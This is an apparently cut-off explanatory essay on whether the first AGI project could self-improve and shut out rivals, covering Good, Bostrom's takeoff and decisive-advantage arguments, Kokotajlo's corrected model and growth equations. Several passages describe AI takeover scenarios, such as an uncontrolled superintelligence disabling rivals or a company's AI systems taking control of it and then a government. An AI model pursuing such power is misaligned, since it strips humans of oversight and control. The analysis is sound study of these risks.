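# Winner-take-all races to artificial general intelligence, and whether the first system would block its rivals

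## The claim, its five steps and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Some people believe that the first project to build one could have it improve itself, pull far ahead of every other project, and then stop anyone from catching up. Whether or not this belief is true, it gives a developer or government that holds it reason to hurry and to keep its work secret.

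The claim joins five steps:

1. AI systems become able to speed up AI research.
2. The speed-up turns a small lead in time into a large gap between what the leader's system and the follower's system can do.
3. The gap gives the leader enough power to override all its rivals, even if they act together.
4. The system, or the people who control it, use that power to stop the rivals.
5. Developers expect such a race, so they hurry and hide their work from one another.

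Each of the first four steps can hold while the next one fails. AI might speed up research equally at every laboratory, leaving the leader no further ahead. A leader might have a much better system but gain no military or political superiority from it, or might gain that superiority and choose not to use it. The race in step 5 depends only on what developers believe, so it could happen even if one of the earlier steps is false.

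### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea behind the first step dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, this machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. In a line reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

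Good's comparison is between machines and people, not between one machine and another or one owner and another. The famous passage mentions no laboratory or country that arrives first and shuts the rest out. His abstract refers to the later machines in the plural, and ultraintelligent machines design all of them. An earlier version, in Good (1959), *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, also concerns machines and people. Good expected people to hand all the problems of science to machines, and thought the result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines dealt with those problems.

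In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered what would happen if there were rival intelligent machines. He wanted there to be only one sooner or later, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He guessed that if the first two appeared in America and Russia, they would hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one. This is nearly the opposite of a race with one winner, because the single machine would come about by merger and he wanted it under shared control.

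Later writers called this mechanism recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do for the term to apply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. By that definition the process has already begun, because AI systems have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and have helped write the code for new AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that the loop need not be one program rewriting itself and can combine AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure. But it distinguishes this kind of research assistance from a sustained process that runs with little human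 direction. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attribute a narrower definition to Favaro and Clark, under which a technology must have fully automated its own improvement.

An intelligence explosion is the strong case, in which recursive self-improvement keeps making progress faster. Good's "unquestionably" hides a condition here. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, better machines might meet ideas that grow harder to find, or the loop might have to wait for something the machines cannot supply quickly, such as computing power or data. Ord writes the standard model as a single equation:

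dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI system's capability, k is a constant, and the left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. The exponent r measures how strongly current capability feeds into the next improvement. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is 1, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the equation A reaches infinity at a definite date.

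Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for that last, infinite case. They call the weaker idea "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Most discussion of races uses "explosion" in the looser sense. The difference seems to matter little, since Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real system to reach infinity.

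### From a time lead to a capability gap

A "lead" can mean two things. A time lead is how long a follower needs to reach what the leader can do today. A capability gap is how much more the leader's system can do than the follower's at a given moment. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

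The same lead in time can produce very different leads in capability. Suppose the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, six months late. If capability (on whatever scale) doubles once a year, the leader's system is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is always 64 times as capable. If progress keeps accelerating, as it does in Ord's equation when r is above 1, the ratio keeps growing even though the follower stays exactly six months behind.

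The result depends on the follower getting the speed-up later than the leader. If both projects instead speed up on the same date and by the same factor, perhaps because both can rent the same AI systems to do their research, the ratio between their systems stays the same. The time lead shrinks, because the follower now takes less time to reach the leader's current level. Much of step 2 therefore depends on whether the leader can keep its best research tools to itself.

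The length of takeoff also matters. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. Neither the start nor the end has an agreed definition. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) places it at the level of the most competent humans, which a system might reach much later. The DeepMind report defines superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Good's machine, which only has to outdo any individual person, probably falls between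 AGI and superintelligence as the DeepMind report defines them.

A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years or decades, though writers draw the line in different places. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale counts months to years as slow, and expects systems like today's language models to take at least that long because they need lengthy training. According to pimpale, in a takeoff of hours or weeks, the first project to begin would be far ahead of any rival before the rival had started. In a slower takeoff, several projects could be in takeoff at once, all improving rapidly and none with a massive lead.

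### What the winner wins

"Winner-take-all" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people switch between them. In business it usually means that one company sells most of the AI that customers buy, while competitors remain free to build something better. Even this may not happen with present capabilities. Genewein and colleagues think it highly likely that falling costs will turn the work today's systems can do into a commodity with interchangeable suppliers, except where a customer needs the very best model, as in defence against cyberattacks.

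A stronger meaning is lasting economic dominance. The leader's income pays for further improvement, which brings in more income, and the follower never catches up. The research organisation RAND has modelled this and calls it a decisive economic advantage. The follower may still trade, grow and keep developing AI.

The full claim requires more than either of these. It requires control over whether rivals may exist at all. Public figures often leave unclear which meaning they intend. Donald Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, could mean any of the three.

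The standard term for a position that would give such control is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means superiority great enough to permit complete world domination. Pablo notes in *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, that whether a technology gives this advantage depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI system that could overwhelm rivals with no advanced AI of their own might achieve little against rivals a few weeks behind.

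Bostrom distinguished having the advantage from using it. pimpale combines the two, counting an advantage as decisive only if its holder has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. This is practical because a weapon that a government would never fire, even in retaliation, does not frighten anyone. But the combined definition makes it harder to tell which step of an argument fails. If a power could have stopped its rivals but chose not to, that would be evidence against step 4 but not against step 3.

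If the holder uses the advantage, the result could be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term covers more than world government in the ordinary sense. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, and a singleton could contain many independent groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does.

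A singleton does not have to come out of a race either. States might create one by agreement, for example to prevent arms races, or one might form because all advanced cultures came to hold the same values. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but this does not imply that the first developer of AGI will be in charge. He also described the route relevant here, in which an agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and uses it to keep others from catching up.

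### Who the winner is

The winner might be the people who control the system, or a system that nobody controls. Good's proviso that the machine be docile already implied this distinction. In terms of international relations, Rendall and colleagues write, a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, with itself at the top. If the superintelligence escaped control, it might take that place instead, and the state that built it first would be among the losers.

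Step 4 needs different evidence in each case. If people control the system, whether they would use its power depends on their aims, on the laws and voters they answer to, and on what they think a rival would do in their place. It also depends on whether control ends up with a government, a company's board or a small group of insiders. pimpale asks whether a rogue employee who held the system for only a few hours could do enough. If no one controls the system, step 4 depends on what aims its training gave it and whether stopping rival systems would serve them.

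The race in step 5 can happen without a winner of either kind, as long as people expect one. Several companies now say openly that they are pursuing recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) names one, a startup called Recursive, which advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". The article also quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked at the competing AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". This is evidence of how one insider saw the two companies, but it doesn't show whether their leaders expect a single winner. Expecting a winner also leads to secrecy, because a rival who learns the leader's methods can shorten the time lead without repeating the research.

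No single body of evidence covers all five steps. Bostrom's chapter on the leading project, in *Superintelligence*, argues for steps 2 to 4, from the capability gap to its use against rivals. Measurements of AI-assisted research test whether the speed-up is real and whether it widens the gap (steps 1 and 2), while RAND's model covers how economic feedback might widen a gap and keep it open (step 2). The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the nearest historical case for the power to override rivals and the decision to use it (steps 3 and 4). Experiments on how AI systems behave bear on step 4 if the system itself would be what stops the rivals. The expectation of a race (step 5) has the most material, which includes game models, the laboratories' offers to slow down, OpenAI's founding as a rival to DeepMind, the decline of open publication, and the rivalry of states. How states behave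 also matters for step 3, because a government that fears the leader may try to sabotage the leader's work before the leader is strong enough to override anyone.

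## Bostrom's argument that the leading project could shut out its rivals

Nick Bostrom's essay on the singleton, published in 2006, already outlines the argument. Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead might use it to hold others back, especially in the technologies that its security depends on. He cited K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a book on nanotechnology, for the idea that a breakthrough might give someone such a lead. He also argued that a bad singleton could last indefinitely. A badly run country today may lose its citizens to emigration, learn from more successful neighbours or suffer an invasion, but a singleton has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might never face a serious challenge from inside either.

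The essay does not explain how one agency would get so far ahead. Bostrom offers an explanation in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 4, he discusses how long an AI system might take to go from human level to superintelligence, a transition he calls the takeoff. In chapter 5, he compares that time with the lead that one project usually has over the next. If the takeoff is short compared with the lead, the first project could become able to dictate the future to everyone else.

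### How fast a system might improve

Bostrom starts the clock when a machine matches a representative adult in a developed country who has the usual access to information and tools. He stops it at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly greater than the combined intelligence of present-day humanity. A takeoff is fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

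rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The speed of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so if both double, the speed stays the same. This fraction cannot produce a forecast, because nobody has said how to measure any of its terms, and Bostrom calls it "merely qualitative". It is useful mainly for separating the question of how much effort will go in from the question of how much improvement each bit of effort will bring.

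Recalcitrance often rises as a project goes on, because people make the easy improvements first. Bostrom gives several reasons why it might fall instead as an AI system nears human level. The programmers might have been missing a single insight, and finding it could take the system from well below human ability to well above it. Or the system might not yet have absorbed much of what people already know. He imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but as fast as a program that can process 500 million web pages. Within a few weeks it would have read the whole Library of Congress and would know much more than any human. Its owners could also buy more hardware. A system that runs on a personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, although scaling up one that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more. He calls such reserves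 an overhang.

Members of an online reading group doubted that these reserves would still be there. In *Superintelligence 6*, the group's discussion of chapter 4, one member asked why a machine that reads so fast would not have read most of the internet while learning to read. Cheap hardware would likewise already be in use if it helped. Another member suggested that a system might be unable to use the material at all until it crossed some threshold, but conceded that the threshold would then need explaining. Large language models have since supported the first objection. They acquire their abilities by training on a large share of the public internet, so this text is already in use before a human-level system exists. The possibility of a missing insight is harder to rule out, but a participant pointed out that one could say the same about any technology, and that single insights rarely have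 such large effects.

The case for growing optimization power seems stronger. Bostrom adds up three sources: the people working on the project, useful work by the outside world, and the system itself. At first the system contributes very little. If it begins to look promising, it attracts more money and researchers, and it gradually does more of the work of improving itself. At what Bostrom calls the "crossover", the system begins to contribute more than the project and the outside world combined. After that, any gain in the system's ability also substantially increases the effort going into the next improvement.

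He works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance is a constant, k, and the system devotes all its intelligence, I, to improving itself:

dI/dt = I/k

This gives exponential growth, the case r = 1 in Ord's equation. In the second case, recalcitrance falls as the system improves, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. People supply a constant effort, c, which by itself would double the system's capacity every 18 months, and the system adds its own effort to theirs:

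dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover, I equals c, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Just before the end of the eighteenth month after the crossover, the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the start, and in the equation its capability then becomes infinite. (Once I is much larger than c, this is close to Ord's equation with r = 2.) Bostrom offers both cases only as illustrations, and expects the assumptions to fail as the system approaches physical limits, if not sooner. The second case ends explosively because it assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier, and he admits that he knows least about that part of the curve.

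A reading group participant in *Superintelligence 6* made a broader complaint about scale. The participant agreed that a promising project would attract more effort, but noted that this happens all the time without any project coming to rival the whole world as a source of useful work. Bostrom does not estimate how much effort a project would attract or where the crossover would lie. He concludes that a slow takeoff is possible but that a fast or moderate one looks more likely.

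### How far ahead the leader would be

To see how long technological leads usually last, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. He describes his estimates of the gaps between the two countries as very approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
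| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical for strategically important technology. Leads used to be much longer. China, for example, kept silk production secret for over two thousand years and made revealing the method punishable by death.

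Six Cold War projects are a small sample, and all of them required a lot of new hardware. An advance in AI might consist mostly of ideas, and Bostrom's closest example of that is cryptography. Cryptographers working for the British government knew two of the most important methods of public-key encryption in the early 1970s. They kept the methods secret, but academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978.

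Bostrom reaches the main result of chapter 5 by comparing these gaps with the length of a takeoff. Every gap in the table is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Two projects are therefore very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, while several would probably go through a slow one together. Either outcome is possible in a moderate takeoff. Bostrom also thinks a project might be able to hide a moderate takeoff while it was happening, whereas news of a slow one would have plenty of time to get out.

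Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time while one is far more capable than the other. Bostrom supposes that a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and that the second project starts six months after the first. The leader then finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. He thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could make permanent by disabling the competing projects. On the same timetable, the follower would finish in month 18, so the leader would have the only superintelligence for six months, the same length as its initial lead. The argument therefore requires that a superintelligence could disable its rivals within those six months, including any that belonged to a well-armed state.

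A shorter lead can also matter a great deal if progress is fast. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 2^3, or 8, times as capable. Under the second of Bostrom's two equations, in which progress keeps accelerating, a leader three months ahead is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower when the follower reaches the crossover. A year later the leader is 2.1 times as capable, and two months after that, 4.2 times.

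These figures assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Followers normally do learn from leaders, and Bostrom compares this imitation to a headwind that slows the leader and helps those behind. But he doubts that the headwind always gets stronger as the gap widens. Like a cyclist who has fallen too far back to be sheltered by the riders in front, a follower that is too far behind might not be able to use the leader's methods even if it knew them. If the leader is itself an AI system, it may also keep secrets better than a human organisation, because it has no unhappy employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

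Bostrom argues that even a follower that watched the leader closely might take many months to switch to a better approach. In the reading group's discussion of chapter 5 (Katja Grace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one participant questioned this, asking why a rival with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Another replied years later that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. Neither delay seems likely to last many months, at least for a government that has stolen everything it needs, so the leader's best protection is probably to prevent the theft.

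The example also gives each project its own source of progress, with one project three months behind the other. Real projects use many of the same published ideas, hire from the same pool of researchers and buy chips from the same manufacturers. When a supplier releases a better chip, both may get it in the same month. Grace observed that before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leading system comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If so, most of the leader's acceleration relative to everyone else must come after the crossover.

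A capability ratio also doesn't translate directly into power. A system that is eight times as good at designing AI does not give its owner eight times as many factories, soldiers or missiles, some of which take years to build. The system might gain power without many of these, for example by disabling a rival's computers, but its success would then depend more on the rival's defences than on the ratio. The comparison of lead with takeoff length addresses step 2. For step 3, Bostrom mostly assumes that a large enough gap in intelligence can become a gap in everything else.

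Bostrom leaves open how large the winning project would be. If most earlier work is public and only one more idea is missing, a small team or even an individual might find it. But he expects governments to watch the most promising projects and take them over if they see a takeoff coming. He also distinguishes the group that builds a system from the group that controls it. For example, about 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, most of them construction workers or building operators. The scientists and engineers who designed the bomb answered to the military, the military to the government, and the government to an electorate of roughly a tenth of the world's adults at that time. Bostrom considers an AI system more likely than a human organisation to use the winner's advantage, since it might not share a government's aversion to risk.

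### Many projects improving together

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 about whether generally intelligent AI systems would be able to improve themselves very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson expected many parties to improve together and trade with one another, so that no single one would leave the rest behind.

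Someone can take this view and still expect very fast change. Bostrom cites Hanson's own estimates that the world economy doubled about every 909 years in farming societies and doubles about every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another shift of the same size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, which is faster than the monthly doubling in the example above. But if the growth came from thousands of firms buying each other's products, there might be no leader eight times as capable as its nearest rival. A quick takeoff produces a single winner only if the acceleration happens largely inside one project.

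Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He meant the ability to invest computing power or better algorithms to yield mental work that produces larger, faster or better-designed minds. High returns would support a fast takeoff but would not quite settle his dispute with Hanson, because an economy in which companies sell one another their improvements can reinvest too, and all its participants would then share the returns.

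Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar case for gradual progress in a guest section of *Superintelligence 7*. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else put together, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. The group also has a reason to sell its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. In a war, selling might strengthen an enemy, but even then Christiano expected allies to pool their technology until there were at most a handful of competing factions.

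Christiano estimated that for a team with a budget of a billion dollars to outcompete the rest of the world, its technology would have to make it something like 10,000 times as productive. One participant objected that a project does not have to outproduce the whole economy, and might need only enough output to overpower the world's armies. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. But a project that starts with a hundred billion dollars needs only a hundredth of the increase, and the largest AI companies now spend far more than the billion he assumed. His calculation therefore gives less reason to doubt that one of these companies could outcompete the world than it gave for the small teams people had in mind in 2014, and less still for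 a government.

The calculation also treats money as a proxy for power. Christiano considered one way this could fail: people could suddenly learn that one resource matters much more than they had thought. If the ability to do AI research abruptly became the most valuable thing in the economy, a company that had owned 0.01% of the world's resources might own 90%. He thought this unlikely, and even less likely if people communicated clearly about what was coming. He worried less about theft, because a firm that came to dominate the economy seemed more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's.

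Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability would probably give someone a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if it took most of the world by surprise. But he did not expect such a jump, and without one he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a winner in a slow takeoff

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a single winner could emerge even if AI developed gradually. In his 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which the research group AI Impacts also published, he assumed for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one project or AI system would still gain the ability to take over the world.

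The usual reply was that one project would then have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo's imagined opponent says that if the leader has an intelligence explosion, so does everyone else, and the world as a whole has a faster one. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which projects discover ideas and either publish or hoard them. Each project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use, which includes all the public ones and its own secret ones. If there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader is hoarding another 100 and its nearest rival another 10, the leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,010. The leader therefore moves about 9% faster, even though the outside world has produced nearly all the ideas that either uses.

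Kokotajlo then asked how long a lead would have to be. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He made such comparisons using Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about nine times out of ten. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had an advantage of about 400 points over the whole world of 1910. If 30 years was enough then, and AI speeds up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, the equivalent lead would be between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that length are fairly common.

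Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, acknowledged that this comparison is speculative. An army sent back from 1939 might have needed more fuel and steel than the industry of 1910 could supply. A lead of decades in military technology also doesn't always bring political control. The United States had such a lead over the Taliban, who were back in power twenty years after the American invasion of Afghanistan.

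People in this debate also cite the Spanish conquests in America. A member of the reading group in *Superintelligence 7* pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each defeated a large empire with a few hundred men, which is hard to attribute to luck. Others replied that European diseases had done much of the damage and that many local people had joined the Spanish side. Kokotajlo later wrote in the same discussion that an AI system might have local help too. It could advise one side in a war between humans and be in charge by the time the war ended. That is plausible, but a small lead in technology would then be only part of the explanation, and a capability ratio would be of little use in predicting who would win.

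The Industrial Revolution seems to count against the claim that a 30-year lead is enough to conquer the world, since no country did so then. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would keep its secrets better, because an entire economy has far more places from which secrets can leak and the spies had decades to work. He expected people to run AI companies and spy on them much as they do now, so he did not expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times as frequent just because research had sped up that much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

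A project that hoards its technology instead of selling it has less money for computers and researchers. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind's parent company kept funding it even though, as of 2019, it had never made a profit. This might not work for long if AI makes the economy grow very quickly. Investors who could afford to support the leader one year might be too poor, relative to the rest of the economy, to support it three years later, unless they owned shares in the companies that were selling their technology. A government could raise the money through taxes. An easier option for a company is to sell the use of its system while keeping the methods secret.

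### The mistake in the argument, and what survives

A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo realised that it contained what he called a "big mistake". He explained the mistake in Kokotajlo (2021), *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), and recommended leaving the essay out of a collection of the best posts of 2019. Many readers had criticised the same part of the argument, but as far as he could tell, none had found this error.

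He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project discovers 10 ideas a year and the leader has kept 30 secret, its nearest rival needs three years to catch up. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the rival discovers 100 ideas a year and catches up in less than four months. To keep its three-year lead, the leader would need to have kept 300 ideas secret.

The error is easy to miss because the lead that the leader needs also becomes shorter. On Kokotajlo's assumptions, a world moving ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution reduces the necessary lead from 30 years to 3, and the leader's actual lead from 3 years to 0.3. The leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs, so faster progress has not brought it any closer to taking over the world. Kokotajlo writes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be "almost as hard" as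 turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

Whether the leader keeps its lead in time depends on where the acceleration comes from. If every project hoards all its ideas, Kokotajlo wrote, they are like two identical cars accelerating up the ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The example of the 1.19-fold and 8-fold gaps describes this situation. If the leader instead makes only 10% of the discoveries it uses and gets the other 90% from public research, most of the acceleration is like a strong wind blowing on both cars at once. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

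In the discussion that followed the review, one reader thought that the essay's main claim survived, since a slow takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but said his argument now supported something close to the opposite conclusion, because the more widely a takeoff is spread among projects, the harder it is for any of them to gain such an advantage. He stood by two of his other premises, that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a soft takeoff and that leads of this length are reasonably common. But he no longer had his reason for thinking that a leader could keep such a lead for several years.

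Another reader asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on a lead in ideas rather than time. If it does, the mistake is less damaging, because the leader's stock of secret ideas does not shrink when everyone speeds up. Kokotajlo thought this might be a better model and described his own as "a bit janky". He suggested testing it by checking whether the lead in years that a conqueror needs has fallen in step with the rise in the number of ideas people produce each year, but nobody in the discussion had the data. It is also unclear why a fixed number of secret ideas should keep its value, since thirty may be decisive when everyone else has a hundred but make little difference when they have ten thousand.

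Kokotajlo still expected secrets to leak more slowly than research speeds up, which would favour the leader. He was unsure whether this would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking of the lead, but he thought a decisive advantage "probably" more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid change. A leader can also attract more talent and investment, gain data from having more users, or lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, though he thought these effects would have to be very strong to make up the difference.

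Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed partly about who the leader would be. To Kokotajlo's surprise, Christiano thought it plausible that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and expected this to take less time as progress accelerated. Christiano's doubts were about smaller organisations such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the United States government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war, probably after the company's own AI systems had taken control of it.

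Even a takeoff of several years might be uneven enough to give one project a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo guessed that a single corporation would probably gain one if 30% of the strategically relevant research happened inside it at the start. He gave no calculation for that figure. It is only three times the 10% share at which the leader's lead in time shrinks dramatically in his own example.

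## Whether AI-assisted research is widening the leader's advantage

Under Kokotajlo's correction, the leader's prospects depend on how much of the acceleration happens inside its own project. By 2026 outsiders could partly measure this, because the largest AI companies were using their own systems to do research. There is fairly good evidence of a speed-up at one company, Anthropic, but outsiders know much less about whether it is advancing faster than its rivals.

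### When research done by AI speeds itself up

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the computers they run on stay the same. Better software lets those computers do more research, which improves the software further. But each round might take longer than the last, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

Researchers who model this loop use a number, r, for the balance between the two effects. It is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. (This r is not the exponent in Ord's equation, although both have their threshold at 1.) Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one. But the software is now twice as good, so the AI researchers work twice as fast. The time needed changes by a factor of

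2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months, if the first takes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

If r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them fit into 41 months. If r is 0.5, progress keeps slowing down even though AI does all the research.

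The formula comes out of a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord gives its central equation as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. When AI does the research, research labour is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If computing power is fixed, L rises in proportion to A, and the total exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if this exponent is above 1, so when λ is greater than β. If λ is 1, r is 1/β.

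Ord points out that A in this model measures efficiency. The company gets more and more AI researchers out of the same machines, but none of them is cleverer than the first. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. An increase in intelligence is much harder to model because there is no agreed scale for it. The progress of chess programs, for example, looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and both are reasonable measures.

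Nobody can yet observe r for research that AI does alone, because people still direct the work at these companies. Any estimate has to come from human research and assume that AI researchers would face the same increase in difficulty. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could accelerate for long. His paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues list among what might be the strongest pieces against the idea, argues that good ideas become harder to find and that bottlenecks would hold the process back. The first objection is a claim that r is low, or will become low, while the bottleneck objection applies even if r is high.

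### Experiments, factories and the time each round takes

The most obvious bottleneck is computing power. AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and if the amount of hardware is fixed, they have to share it. Suppose β is 0.5, so that each doubling of software quality takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. If twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work, this is the r = 2 row of the table. If they do only 1.41 times as much, because many of them are waiting for a computer, each doubling takes as long as the one before and the acceleration disappears. Better software can help by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers can choose experiments that teach them more. How much this would help is hard to work out by reasoning alone.

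AI could also improve hardware. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. They expect AI to automate the software loop first, and the delay in that loop is the time it takes to train a new model. The chip production loop would probably come last, and it has the longest delays because it requires building factories. A software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion needs the first two, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three. The second and third types would start more gradually, but Forethought considers them possible even if software progress stalls.

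These types seem to affect a race differently. A company can improve its software on the computers it already has, without telling anyone. But to benefit from better chips, it normally has to work with designers and manufacturers, who have other customers. A full-stack explosion would therefore be harder to keep inside one company, unless that company or its government also controlled the suppliers.

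Ord's paper adds a limit that applies even when resources are plentiful. Every feedback loop takes some time to complete, which he calls the generation time. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds. Designing a better process for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The very short loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

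He shows that capability can reach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined such a case in 1985. If the first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years, and each doubling halves the time the next one needs, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and all of them finish within 4 years. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, even one minute, capability cannot reach infinity at a definite date, however large the improvement in each generation, though progress could still be faster than exponential for a while.

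Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the familiar rate.
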